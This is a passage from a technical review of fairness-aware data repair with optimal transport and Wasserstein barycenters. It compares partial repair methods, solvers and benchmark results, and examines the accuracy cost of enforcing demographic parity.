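Langbridge and colleagues say that this condition is sufficient for statistical parity, but it guarantees parity only within each level of U. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another are graduates, and an employer hires half of all graduates and a tenth of everyone else, whatever their group. The employer hires 26% of the first group and 18% of the second, a ratio of 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule. Whether this is fair depends on whether education is a legitimate reason for the difference, which is not a mathematical question.

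Langbridge and colleagues measure the dependence on S that remains after repair with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. They average it over both directions and over the levels of U. This measure doesn't depend on any particular classifier. They report that, on simulated data and the Adult census data, the repair effectively removed the dependence on S from archive records outside the research sample.

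### Small groups

Splitting people by both U and S produces four subgroups, and each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number, so some subgroups will be very small. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, address this with a rule for when to stop collecting labelled data. Within each subgroup, the values observed so far divide the number line into cells, and a probability model describes the uncertainty about the share of people in each cell. Each new person's value splits a cell and changes the model. Collection stops when the change, measured by a smoothed Kullback–Leibler divergence, falls below a chosen threshold.

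The rule gives each subgroup its own required size. If a subgroup makes up 2% of the population and needs 200 people, an organisation that samples at random needs about 10,000 labelled records, and fewer if it can recruit from the subgroup directly. Langbridge and colleagues say that a subgroup suffers from representation bias when its expected number in the sample is below its required size. This definition is more useful than requiring equally large subgroups, because some distributions are harder to learn than others. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and the researchers developed the rule for one feature.

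Errors in the map also affect a minority more. When the weights are the population shares, a member of a 10% minority with features x moves to 0.1x + 0.9T(x), where T is the estimated map to the majority. That person's repaired features therefore include nine tenths of any error in T, while a majority member's include only a tenth of any error in the reverse map. Equal weights would make both fractions one half but would increase total displacement.

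### More features need far larger samples

With many features, even a large group leaves most of the feature space empty. Suppose people are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, with one dimension per feature, and each of n sampled people is the center of a ball of radius r. Together the balls cover at most n times the volume of one ball, so if r is small enough, at least half the population lies outside all of them. The table gives the largest r for which this argument works.

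| Features | r with 1,000 people | r with 1,000,000 people | Sample growth needed to halve r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.0004 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.58 | about a million times |

If each of ten features runs from 0 to 1 and the sample has 1,000 people, at least half of all newcomers are 0.43 or more away from everyone in the sample. The positions that any map fitted to that sample assigns them are therefore guesses.

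Estimates of transport share this problem. For distributions with a density and more than four features, the W₂ distance between a sample of n people and the distribution it came from shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/d)

where d is the number of features. Work on this rate goes back to Richard Dudley in 1969. Halving the error requires 2^d times as many people. The rate also determines how much worse off a small group is. A group one tenth the size of another has an error about 58% larger with five features and 26% larger with ten, if the two distributions are otherwise alike. The relative disadvantage shrinks as features are added only because the large group's estimate also becomes poor.

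Real data are often easier than this, because correlated features confine the data to a smaller part of the feature space. Smoothness also helps. De-Diego and colleagues cite work by Vacher and colleagues, who estimate the distance and then the map in polynomial time with better error bounds. A designer who uses only means and covariances avoids most of the problem, but can leave differences in the shape of the groups' distributions.

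*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* quotes a bound that looks more encouraging. If the barycenter consists of n points and the sample from each group has m people, the error in the barycenter's objective (the weighted average squared distance) is at most a constant times

√(n(d + 1)/m)

This bound falls with the square root of m, whatever the number of features. But with 1,000 points and ten features, the square-root term drops below 1 only when each group has more than 11,000 people, and describing a ten-dimensional distribution well takes far more than 1,000 points. The bound also covers only the value of the objective, not where the map sends a particular person.

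Barycenters are also NP-hard to compute, even approximately, when the number of features and the number of groups can both grow. This result doesn't apply to repairs between two groups, but a lender who combines sex, race and age bands could soon have dozens of groups and would need an inexact method.

### Moving points towards a barycenter

The gradient-flow solver, first posted in October 2025, computes an approximate barycenter without a neural network. It stores the barycenter as a list of points and moves them into place.

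1. Scatter the points at random.
2. Draw a small batch of people from each group.
3. Compute an approximate transport plan between the points and each batch, using Cuturi's entropy term.
4. For each point, find the average position of its partners in each group, and move the point a little towards the weighted average of these positions.
5. Repeat with fresh batches until the points settle.

A point at the weighted average of its partners does not move, which is the same balance condition that gave the Gaussian barycenter. Once the points stop moving, the designer aligns each group with them.

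Using batches made the solver 2 to 50 times faster than an earlier one, which loads every record at once and ran out of memory beyond 16,384 barycenter points. The convergence proof relies on an inequality that researchers have proved for Gaussian groups under some conditions and, in this paper, for groups from one location-scatter family. It is not known whether the inequality holds in general. Like the exact program, the solver outputs a list of points, so repairing a new person's data takes another calculation.

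### Learning the direction of travel

Neural solvers train a network that can move anyone, including people outside the sample. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching* (Montesuma, 2026) describes one such solver, BaryFM. Its network takes a position in feature space, a time between 0 and 1, a group and a set of barycenter weights, and returns a direction and speed. A person starts at their own features at time 0 and follows the network's output until time 1, when they should have reached the barycenter.

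1. Draw a batch from each group and a random set of barycenter weights.
2. Build a rough barycenter for the batch. The solver starts with weighted averages of randomly combined people and improves them by averaging the estimated maps, as in Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues' iteration. One part of the network estimates the transport plans.
3. Use the plans to pair members of each group with points of the barycenter.
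4. For each pair, pick a random time, find the matching position on the straight line between them, and train the other part of the network to predict the displacement from start to end.

In the hiring example, the person who scored 1 has to move to 1.5. Halfway through, at time 0.5, they are at 1.25, and the network should return the full displacement of +0.5. When several pairs cross the same position at the same time, the network learns their average displacement.

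To repair a new applicant's data, the solver follows the arrows in 100 small steps. The network is trained only once and works for every choice of weights. On spiral-shaped test data with known barycenters, the solver was about as accurate as the gradient flow and roughly 10,000 times faster at producing each new barycenter.

Small batches, the entropy term, a limited number of averaging rounds and discrete time steps each add an approximation, and Montesuma acknowledges that these bias the result. The repaired groups are therefore only approximately alike, and the method provides no measure of how far apart they remain.

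### Repairing features alone or with labels

The gradient-flow paper also compares two kinds of repair. One moves each group's features X onto a common distribution. The other moves X and the true label Y together, using the squared distance

‖x − x′‖² + β‖y − y′‖²

where β sets how much a change of label costs. If joint repair is exact, the groups have the same features, the same rate of good labels and the same relation between the two.

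The researchers tested both on data about census income (Adult), rearrest (COMPAS), credit-card default (Credit) and the law school bar exam (Law), and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows accuracy and the disparate impact ratio for the unrepaired data and for each repair. A ratio further from 1 in either direction means less parity. On Adult by sex, the unrepaired ratio is 1.955, about the inverse of the usual figure, so the men's rate appears to be the numerator.

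| Data and protected attribute | Accuracy: none | X alone | X and Y | Ratio: none | X alone | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.808 | 0.792 | 0.793 | 1.955 | 1.011 | 0.990 |
| Adult, race | 0.808 | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.613 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| Adult, sex and race | 0.808 | 0.792 | 0.848 | 2.130 | 1.031 | 0.905 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.674 | 0.659 | 0.666 | 1.973 | 1.018 | 1.050 |
| Credit, sex | 0.812 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.922 | 1.044 | 1.087 |
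| Law, sex | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.618 | 0.938 | 0.996 | 1.018 |

Repairing X alone came closer to parity in every row except Adult by sex, where the two repairs were practically tied. Joint repair was more accurate in every row except Law. On a fifth data set, used to predict crime rates in communities, both repairs nearly eliminated the gap between the groups' average predictions, but the squared error rose from 0.018 to 0.037 with repair of X alone and to 0.042 with joint repair.

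Joint repair had the best average rank of the six methods tested, 3.14 compared with 3.64 for repairing X alone. The other four ranked between 3.36 and 3.64, so this is a weak basis for preferring joint repair. The accuracies above 0.808 on Adult also need an explanation, because a repair that removes information rarely improves predictions of the original labels. If the researchers scored the models against repaired labels, part of the gain would come from labels that are easier to predict. Employers and lenders care about actual outcomes, so the test labels should stay as they were recorded.

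Credit was a poor test of either repair because its ratio was 0.922 before any repair, already closer to 1 than the 1.087 after joint repair.

### Fairness and accuracy across solvers

Montesuma's 2026 benchmark covers more solvers and weights all groups equally. Its four data sets are Adult (45,222 people, 5 features), COMPAS (5,278 people, 8 features), Credit (30,000 people, 22 features) and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, or NLSY (209,863 records, 5 features). The NLSY task is to predict whether income is at or above the median, and the four NLSY groups are formed from sex and race. Montesuma trained a logistic regression on the data repaired by each solver.

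The table shows selected solvers on COMPAS and NLSY. The two sample-based solvers store the barycenter as points. The discrete barycenter, the older method, loads every record at once. The normalizing flow uses an invertible network, and neural optimal transport trains pairs of networks against each other. The unbalanced version does not have to match each group's distribution exactly.

| Solver | Type | COMPAS accuracy (%) | COMPAS ratio | NLSY accuracy (%) | NLSY ratio |
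|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 69.19 | 0.662 | 83.69 | 0.840 |
| Discrete barycenter | sample-based | 67.02 | 1.013 | 81.27 | 0.960 |
| Gradient flow | sample-based | 65.94 | 0.981 | 81.00 | 0.998 |
| Normalizing flow | neural | 67.42 | 0.871 | 83.05 | 0.942 |
| Neural optimal transport | neural | 68.09 | 0.916 | 82.34 | 1.014 |
| Unbalanced neural optimal transport | neural | 68.05 | 0.853 | 83.00 | 0.947 |
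| BaryFM | neural | 67.55 | 1.023 | 82.39 | 1.001 |

Montesuma concludes that sample-based solvers improve fairness but lose accuracy, while neural solvers tend to preserve accuracy but leave a fairness gap. The Adult results fit this pattern. The ratio was 0.509 before repair. The two sample-based solvers raised it to 1.019 and 1.030 but lost about two points of accuracy. The normalizing flow raised it only to 0.652 and the unbalanced network to 0.780. These networks probably don't move each group all the way to the barycenter, so the repaired features keep some of the group differences and the predictive information in them.

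The pattern has exceptions. On NLSY, neural optimal transport and BaryFM came within 0.014 of parity and lost less accuracy than the sample-based solvers. But some networks failed badly. One lowered the Adult ratio to 0.357, worse than no repair, and another scored 1.505 on COMPAS with a standard deviation of 1.041.

BaryFM had the best overall balance in the benchmark. Its ratio on the Adult data set averaged 1.013, but with a standard deviation of 0.168, a single run could easily fall below the 0.8 threshold or overshoot parity. Montesuma also chose which version of BaryFM to report after comparing six variants on the same four data sets, which favours BaryFM over methods that were not selected this way.

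The Credit dataset is again a weak test, because its ratio was 0.974 before repair, which left almost nothing to fix. Predicting "no default" for everyone would satisfy parity exactly and be right 77.9% of the time, more often than the gradient flow, whose accuracy was 77.03%.

Each NLSY ratio is the average of three ratios, one for each group compared with the favoured one, which hides differences between groups. For example, ratios of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 have the same average as three ratios of 1.

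### A stronger test of what remains

Both benchmarks measure parity on small tables using a particular classifier, which in Montesuma's case is a logistic regression. The results are useful to someone who will use that model at that cutoff. But barycenter repair is supposed to prevent any classifier from telling the groups apart, and a linear model can easily miss a remaining difference. For example, if a logistic regression on two test scores gave weight to only one of them, its disparate impact ratio would be about 1 even if the scores had opposite correlations in the two groups.

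A more demanding test would split the people into three parts. The designer computes the maps on the first part. An auditor then uses those maps to repair the other two parts, trains several strong models on the second to predict S from X̃, and measures their balanced error rates on the third. The models should include boosted decision trees and neural networks, because these can find interactions between features.

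A balanced error rate of 0.40 would mean that some classifier has a parity gap of 20 percentage points, even if the logistic regression has none. To meet the four-fifths rule at a selection rate of 20%, the repair must keep every predictor's balanced error rate at 0.475 or above.

Distinguishing a balanced error rate of 0.475 from the 0.5 of blind guessing takes a lot of data. With 1,250 people from each group in the final part, the standard error of a rate near 0.5 is 0.01. COMPAS has 2,103 Caucasian defendants, so only 853 would remain for computing the maps and training the predictors. For a group of a few hundred people, an audit can detect only large failures.

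## Moving the data only part of the way

The four-fifths rule requires a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8, while total repair aims for 1. On the German credit data, total repair left the classifier that Feldman and colleagues trained no better than chance. They therefore let the user choose an amount of repair r, from 0 for the original data to 1 for total repair. But there are several ways to repair data partially, and two data sets with the same r can differ greatly in how easily a classifier can guess the group.

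### Everyone part of the way, or some people all the way

Geometric repair moves everyone a fraction r of the way along the straight line to their place in the barycenter:

x̃ = (1 − r) x + r T_s(x)

In the SAT example, total repair sends a man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 both to 625. With r = 0.4, the man gets 550 and the woman 700. Feldman and colleagues defined this repair for one feature at a time. They proved that it preserves the order of people within each group and moves each group exactly a fraction r of its earth mover's distance to the common distribution.

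Del Barrio and colleagues extended the formula to several features at once and proposed random repair as an alternative. A biased coin, independent of the person's features, group and label, decides whether that person moves:

x̃ = T_s(x) with probability r, and x̃ = x otherwise

With r = 0.4, the man has a 40% chance of getting 625 and otherwise keeps his 500.

Feldman and colleagues also described a rank-based version called combinatorial repair. It lists each group's value at a person's rank and moves the person part of the way through that list towards the median. Suppose five groups have the values 400, 420, 450, 500 and 560 at some rank. Half repair moves the person with 560 to 500, the next value on the list, while geometric repair would give 505. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues moved people through all the values that a feature takes in the data, so the repaired values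 look like real ones. This suits features such as whole years of education. However, this repair can reverse the order of two people in the same group.

They conjectured but did not prove that the fairness of rank-based repair is monotone in r, so that more repair never makes the group easier to guess. In their tests on three data sets, with r rising in steps of 0.1, the rank-based and geometric versions gave similar ratios and utility. Some partially repaired data sets gave ratios above 1, which they counted as unfair to the majority.

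### Distance and overlap

An example from del Barrio and colleagues shows how geometric and random repair differ. A single feature is spread evenly over [2, 3] in one group and over [−3, −2] in the other. With equal weights, the barycenter is uniform on [−½, ½], and every value moves 2.5 to reach it.

Under geometric repair, the groups occupy [2 − 2.5r, 3 − 2.5r] and [2.5r − 3, 2.5r − 2]. They first touch at r = 0.8, when one covers [0, 1] and the other [−1, 0]. Until then, the sign of the repaired feature reveals everyone's group. The total variation distance between the repaired groups, which determines how well the best classifier can guess the group, is

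TV = min(1, 5(1 − r))

Random repair turns each group's distribution into a mixture, with weight r on the barycenter and weight 1 − r on the original distribution. The barycenter part is the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one distribution from the other. The total variation distance between the repaired groups is therefore exactly 1 − r times the original distance, which is consistent with the upper bound of 1 − r that Del Barrio and colleagues proved. The parity gap of any fixed classifier shrinks by the same factor.

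| r | TV under geometric repair | TV under random repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If the groups start far enough apart, geometric repair can leave them perfectly distinguishable for r arbitrarily close to 1. For example, groups that start on [100, 101] and [−101, −100] stay perfectly distinguishable until r passes 0.995.

This is because transport measures how far points move, while predictability depends on how much the groups overlap. If we match the members of two groups so that as many pairs as possible have identical features, total variation (TV) is the share of pairs that still differ. A pair 0.01 apart counts as much as a pair 5 apart. Geometric repair narrows every gap but closes none before r = 1, whereas random repair completely closes a fraction r of them. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework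 for machine learning models* (2020) also reports that random repair controls TV tightly and geometric repair does not.

Geometric repair can make a person's group easier to guess. Suppose half of group 0 scores 40 and half scores 50, while half of group 1 scores 50 and half scores 60. Half of each group scores 50, so TV is 0.5. Moving everyone halfway to the barycenter, which has scores of 45 and 55, puts group 0 at 42.5 and 52.5 and group 1 at 47.5 and 57.5. The groups no longer share any score, so TV rises to 1. Random repair with r = 0.5 would lower it to 0.25.

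The advantage of random repair is smaller when the groups overlap smoothly. The bell curves centred on 40 and 60, with standard deviations of 10, start with a TV of 0.68. At r = 0.5, geometric repair lowers it to 0.38 and random repair to 0.34. But random repair moves half the people by 10 points, an average squared displacement of 50, while geometric repair moves everyone by 5 points, an average of 25. If the average squared displacement were limited to 25, random repair could move only a quarter of the people and would leave TV at 0.51. Geometric repair is therefore the better choice here for a user who wants to limit squared displacement.

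Random repair also makes it easy to calculate how much repair a guarantee needs. To guarantee that every classifier selecting a share a of the disadvantaged group satisfies the four-fifths rule, TV must be at most a/4. For the bell curves and a selection rate of 20%, r must be at least about 0.93, which is almost complete repair.

*Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) replaces the fraction r with a list of tolerances for the remaining differences. Tolerances of zero give total repair, and larger ones allow a repair that distorts the data less. The tolerances and their number determine an upper bound on TV.

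### Partial repair on the Adult data

Del Barrio and colleagues compared geometric and random repair using the same 2,500 Adult test records and the same models as for total repair. They ran random repair 100 times and averaged the results. The table gives the amount of repair that brought the confidence interval for the disparate impact ratio to the 0.8 level, and the share of wrong predictions at that amount. The last column repeats the results for total repair by procedure B, which splits people into weighted copies.

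| Model | Error without repair | Random repair | Geometric repair | Error after total repair (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.2064 | r = 0.3, error 0.2068 | r = 0.55, error 0.2136 | 0.2077 |
| Random forest | 0.168 | r = 0.5, error 0.1927 | r = 0.5, error 0.2076 | 0.2045 |

Random repair added fewer mistakes than geometric repair with both models. Among the 2,500 people, random repair added about 1 mistake with logistic regression and geometric repair added 18. With the random forest, random repair added about 62 and geometric repair about 99.

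Total repair by procedure B also had a lower error than partial geometric repair with both models, and it gave a ratio of 1. With logistic regression, stopping random repair at r = 0.3 led to only about 2 fewer mistakes than total repair, so there was almost no trade-off. Stopping at r = 0.5 led to about 30 fewer mistakes with the forest.

The "0.8 level" probably refers to the top of the confidence interval, since Del Barrio and colleagues describe the unrepaired logistic regression as having disparate impact at level 0.555, the top of its interval. If so, the estimated ratios were still below 0.8 at the repair amounts in the table, and raising the ratio itself to 0.8 would likely take more repair. If the classifier selects fully repaired people as often as it originally selected men, random repair raises a ratio of 0.496 to 0.8 only when r reaches about 0.6.

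The forest's error under random repair is also higher than the theory predicts. Del Barrio and colleagues show that it should be a weighted average of the errors on original and totally repaired data, which is 0.186 at r = 0.5, but the observed error is 0.1927. The copies that Procedure B produces, about two per person, may explain the difference. If each copy counted as a full record, repairing half the people would mean that two thirds of the records were repaired, and the predicted error would be 0.192. The true amount of random repair would then be larger than the stated r, and the comparison of 0.3 with 0.55 would be too favourable to random repair.

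Geometric repair did better with the forest, where its ratio was similar to random repair's at first but became higher as r grew. With logistic regression, random repair gave the higher ratio. Some of geometric repair's lead with the forest may be overshoot, because total repair by procedure A had also taken the forest past parity.

### A straight line for model outputs

Xu and Strohmer reached a result that seems to favour geometric repair. They applied the barycenter to a model's predictions instead of its inputs and asked which predictions lose the least accuracy for a given level of disparity. Their theorem uses these quantities:

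- L is the root-mean-square difference between a model's predictions and the ideal ones, which are the average true label for people with given features in a given group.
- D is the disparity: draw two people at random, take the squared W₂ distance between their groups' predictions, average over all such draws, and take the square root.
- V is the value of L when the ideal predictions have moved all the way to their barycenter, which is the smallest loss that achieves parity.

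For any model,

L + D/√2 ≥ V

and the two sides are equal only if the model's predictions are the ideal ones after geometric repair by some amount r. In that case L = rV and D/√2 = (1 − r)V, so the best trade-offs between L and D form a straight line.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Moving the ideal predictions to those of any model covers a distance L, and a second move takes that model's groups onto their own barycenter. The groups then have the same distribution of predictions, so the two distances must add up to at least V, the shortest distance from the ideal predictions to parity. The second distance is exactly D/√2 with two groups or a single score per person. With three or more groups and several outputs per person it can be longer, so the proof establishes the theorem only in the simpler cases.

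The line is straight in L, the square root of the extra squared error. The extra squared error is r²V², so half repair adds only a quarter as much as total repair. In the earlier salary example, with means of 40 and 60 and standard deviations of 6 and 10, total repair adds 104 to the mean squared error. Half repair adds 26 and halves the W₂ distance between the groups, from 20.4 to 10.2.

A user can also set a limit d on the disparity D and compute the amount of repair needed to meet it, r = 1 − d/(√2 V). *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) places its relaxed solution on the same path, a fraction 1 − √α of the way to the barycenter. This leaves a fraction α of the original squared disparity, so a user who accepts a quarter of it moves the data halfway.

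### Why both results hold

The straight line depends on measuring disparity by W₂. Halving the W₂ distance in the salary example leaves one group with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 7, and the other with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 9. If a lender approves everyone with a predicted salary above 60, it approves 1.6% of the first group and 29% of the second. W₂ is a sensible measure when people receive the prediction itself, such as a salary offer, but it does not usefully bound the parity gap at a cutoff.

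The best partial repair depends on how the remaining difference between groups is measured. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) found in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* that, for squared loss and two groups, limits on the W₁, W₂ and W∞ distances lead to soft-thresholding, shrinkage and clipping respectively. Suppose the groups' predicted salaries differ by 2, 6 and 10 at three ranks. Shrinkage by half, which is geometric repair, leaves gaps of 1, 3 and 5. Soft-thresholding by 4 subtracts 4 from each gap, stopping at zero, and leaves 0, 2 and 6. Clipping at 5 reduces any larger gap to 5 and leaves 2, 5 and 5.

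Penalizing total variation gives results even further from the geometric path. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) found that a squared W₂ penalty produces a smooth compromise across the whole population, while a total variation penalty enforces parity for a subset of people. Random repair also gives parity to a subset, but it picks those people at random, whereas an optimal method can choose the people whose data needs to move the least.

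The theorem also concerns outputs, whereas del Barrio and colleagues repaired inputs. A classifier can turn a small difference in inputs into a large difference in decisions, as the sign rule does in the uniform example. Xu and Strohmer note that their theorem does not carry over directly to features, because repairing them changes the information available to the model. They approximate the best trade-off by moving the features and labels the same fraction of the way and training a model on the result. Each value of r needs its own training run, and with neural networks the randomness of training made the curve jagged, while the curve for repaired outputs was smooth.

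### Identical people, different repairs

Random repair can treat two identical people differently. Suppose two men scored 500 on the SAT and the university admits everyone above 600. If the coin selects only one of them for repair, his score rises to 625 and he is admitted, while the other keeps his 500 and is rejected. The coin can also reverse the order within a group. For example, a man who scored 480 can move to 595 and overtake an unrepaired man who scored 550. This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes, which Feldman and colleagues trace to work by Cynthia Dwork and others. Geometric repair avoids both problems when there is one feature, because it repairs equal scores in the same group equally and preserves the order within each group.

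Averaging a person's position over many coin flips turns random repair into geometric repair, because the average is r T_s(x) + (1 − r) x. In the uniform example, the averaged groups would again be perfectly distinguishable at r = 0.8. Under random repair, the groups overlap only because some people move all the way and others stay where they were.

Another option is to transport only the highest scores, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) do in *FairPOT*. They move a top fraction of the disadvantaged group's risk scores and leave the other group's unchanged. People with the same score in the same group get the same treatment, and the adjustment falls on the high scores that matter most in settings such as medical screening. Liu and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods that adjust scores, but they measure fairness by how well the scores rank people across groups, not by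 parity. Two patients with almost equal scores can also end up far apart if only one of them is above the cutoff for adjustment.

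## What the barycenter costs in accuracy, and other targets

The argument for the barycenter is that it makes the groups alike while moving the data least. Less movement is useful only if it preserves accuracy. Del Barrio and colleagues offered a theorem to show that it does, but the proof contains an error and the theorem is false as stated. The theorem is still the standard justification, and De-Diego and colleagues relied on it in 2025.

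### The theorem

Let η_s(x) be the chance that a person in group s with features x has the good label:

η_s(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = s)

A classifier that uses both X and S makes the fewest errors by predicting the good label whenever η_s(x) is above ½. A classifier trained on repaired data uses only X̃. The excess risk is the lowest error achievable from X̃ minus the lowest error achievable from X and S.

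The theorem assumes that η_s changes smoothly, so that moving a person's features by a distance d changes the chance of a good label by at most K × d. If K is 0.01 per point on a test, ten points change the chance by at most ten percentage points. For any common target distribution ν, the claim is

excess risk ≤ 2√2 K √(π₀ W₂(μ₀, ν)² + π₁ W₂(μ₁, ν)²)

The barycenter minimises the expression under the root, by definition. With two groups the minimum is π₀π₁W₂(μ₀, μ₁)², so the bound becomes

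excess risk ≤ 2√2 K √(π₀π₁) W₂(μ₀, μ₁)

The 2018 paper and Gordaliza Pastor's thesis both give the final formula with W₂ squared. That must be a misprint, because an error rate should not depend on the units of measurement. Measuring income in cents instead of dollars divides K by 100 and multiplies W₂ by 100, which leaves K × W₂ unchanged but multiplies K × W₂² by 100.

The proof has four steps.

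1. Take the best rule for someone who knows X and S, and apply it to the repaired features. It predicts the good label when η_s(T_s(x)) is above ½.
2. This rule does worse than the original only for people whose prediction changes. Each change adds |2η_s(x) − 1| to the expected error.
3. If the prediction changes, η_s(x) and η_s(T_s(x)) lie on opposite sides of ½. The gap between η_s(x) and ½ is then no larger than the gap between η_s(x) and η_s(T_s(x)).
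4. By the smoothness assumption, that gap is at most K times the distance the person moved. The extra error is therefore at most 2K times the average distance, which in turn is at most 2K times the root-mean-square distance.

### The error in the proof

The rule in step 1 uses S to choose between η₀ and η₁, but the theorem is about classifiers that use only X̃.

For example, suppose a single feature X is uniform on [−1, 1] in each of two equally large groups. The chance of a good label is (1 + x)/2 in group 0 and (1 − x)/2 in group 1, so high values of X predict a good label in group 0 and a bad one in group 1. Since X has the same distribution in both groups, the barycenter is that distribution, transport leaves every value unchanged, and the bound on the excess risk is zero.

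A classifier that uses S predicts the good label for positive x in group 0 and for negative x in group 1, and its error rate is 25%. Without S, every value of x has a good label half the time, so no classifier has an error rate below 50%. The excess risk is therefore 0.25.

The repair can do harm even compared with training on X without S, which also gives an error of 50% in this example. Suppose we add a second feature that runs from 0 to 0.001 in group 0 and from 0.002 to 0.003 in group 1, and has no bearing on the label. It identifies everyone's group, so a classifier trained on the two original features has an error of 25%. The repair moves people by only 0.001 on average but raises the lowest possible error to 50%, an increase of 0.25, while the theorem would allow an increase of only about 0.0014.

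The 2019 conference version did not correct the mistake. The thesis chapter based on that paper repeats the theorem and the step that uses S, and the 2020 review by del Barrio and colleagues restates the bound relative to the same rule, which uses S. The inequality holds for a classifier that receives S along with X̃, but it is not useful there. If the repair is one-to-one, such a classifier can undo it and lose no accuracy, and parity is no longer guaranteed.

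### What hiding the group costs

The actual loss can be worked out from the way repair pairs people. When both groups have densities, each point of the barycenter receives one kind of person from group 0 and one from group 1, and a classifier that sees only X̃ must treat these partners alike. Let p₀ and p₁ be their chances of a good label. If both are above ½, or both below, the best decision is the same for both partners and hiding the group costs nothing. If they lie on opposite sides of ½, one partner gets the wrong decision, and the pair adds

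min(π₀ |2p₀ − 1|, π₁ |2p₁ − 1|)

to the error. The excess risk is the average of this cost over all pairs, with a cost of zero for pairs that agree.

Suppose two equally large groups contain partners who would repay a loan with chances of 0.7 and 0.4. A lender who knows the group approves the first and refuses the second, and is wrong 35% of the time. A lender who doesn't know the group approves both, because their average chance is 0.55, and is wrong 45% of the time. If the chances were 0.9 and 0.6 instead, both lenders would approve everyone, so the repair wouldn't reduce accuracy.

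The cost of a pair is never more than 2π₀π₁ |p₀ − p₁|. This gives a correct version of the theorem under one more assumption, that the same features imply the same chance of a good label in both groups (η₀ = η₁). Then

excess risk ≤ 2π₀π₁ K W₂(μ₀, μ₁)

Hacker and Wiedemann's college example satisfies this assumption if each applicant's score equals their chance of graduating. Group A's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and group B's from 0.5 to 1. The lowest possible error is 0.25 before repair and 0.375 after, so the excess risk is 0.125. The corrected bound gives 0.25, and the original formula gives 0.71, which is more than the excess risk could be. No classifier that satisfies parity has an error below 0.375 here, so the loss comes from parity and not from the choice of repair.

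The extra assumption often fails. In Gordaliza Pastor's simulation, where procedure B doubled the error, each group had its own logistic model for the labels. If the first of the six listed coefficients is the intercept, four of the five features have opposite effects in the two groups. The original features predicted a person's group correctly about 91% of the time, so a classifier could usually infer which model applied. Repairing the data removed that information. Part of the increase in error may also come from using a classifier trained on unrepaired data.

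### Flipping the sign

In the example with opposite effects, a different repair hides the group without any loss of accuracy. It leaves group 0 unchanged and replaces x by −x in group 1. Both groups are still spread evenly over [−1, 1], so X̃ is independent of S. A high value is now a good sign in both groups, and the best error is 25%, the same as with S. The flip moves people by an average squared distance of 2/3, compared with zero for the barycenter.

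School marks can behave like this, since 1 is the best mark in Germany and 5 is the best in Hungary. An employer comparing applicants from the two systems would want to reverse one scale first, even if the marks had the same distribution in both countries.

The flip works only because the designer knows how the labels depend on the feature. If high values were a good sign in both groups, flipping one of them would raise the best error from 25% to 50%. Del Barrio and colleagues assume that the designer has no access to Y, and the designer then can't tell from the two feature distributions which case applies. Moving people as little as possible is a sensible default in that situation, because features usually mean much the same thing in both groups. But it is a guess about the labels, and a designer who has labels should check it by fitting a model to each group and comparing the two models.

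Xu and Strohmer go further and claim that their repaired data preserve as much information for squared-error prediction as the fairness constraint allows. They search over all repairs that apply one map to each group's features and another to its labels, which includes the flip. In a Gaussian version of the example, X has a standard normal distribution in both groups, and Y equals X plus noise in one group and −X plus noise in the other. Their Gaussian maps change nothing, because the features and the ideal predictions already have the same distributions in both groups. With groups of equal size, the best prediction from the features alone is zero for everyone, and its mean squared error is 1 plus the variance of the noise. The flip reduces the error to the variance of the noise.

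Their exact characterisation of the best representation depends on an assumption they call mild. Any assumption under which the barycenter is optimal must exclude this example. Their empirical claim is about particular data sets, where features may well have similar effects across groups.

### Moving scores instead of features

Output transport applies the barycenter to a model's predictions. A designer trains the best available model, using S as an input if that helps, and then moves each group's scores onto their common barycenter by matching ranks. In this setting, the barycenter can be proved to be the best choice without a smoothness assumption.

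Let f(X, S) be the average label for people with given features in a given group, which is the ideal prediction for squared error. The mean squared error of any other prediction h is the error of f plus the average squared difference between h and f. If h satisfies parity, it has the same distribution in every group, so it moves each group's ideal scores onto a common distribution. The cheapest way of doing that is transport to the barycenter. With two groups, the extra squared error is exactly

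π₀π₁ W₂(score distribution of group 0, score distribution of group 1)²

The 2020 review credits this result to earlier work by Le Gouic and colleagues, and *Fair regression with Wasserstein barycenters* derives the optimal predictor explicitly. That paper also proposes estimating this predictor in two stages, first the ordinary predictor and then the transformation. The second stage needs only the distribution of scores in each group, so it can use unlabeled data.

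In the college example, the two groups' scores are 0.5 apart, and parity adds 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to a squared error of 0.167. In the example with opposite effects, the ideal scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, so no score has to move. A cutoff at 0.5 selects half of each group and is wrong 25% of the time.

The same scores also give the most accurate yes-or-no decision under parity. A classifier that selects the same share of both groups is most accurate when it takes the top scorers in each and stops at the rank where the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by population share, falls to ½. That average is the W₂ barycenter score, so the best rule selects everyone whose repaired score is above ½.

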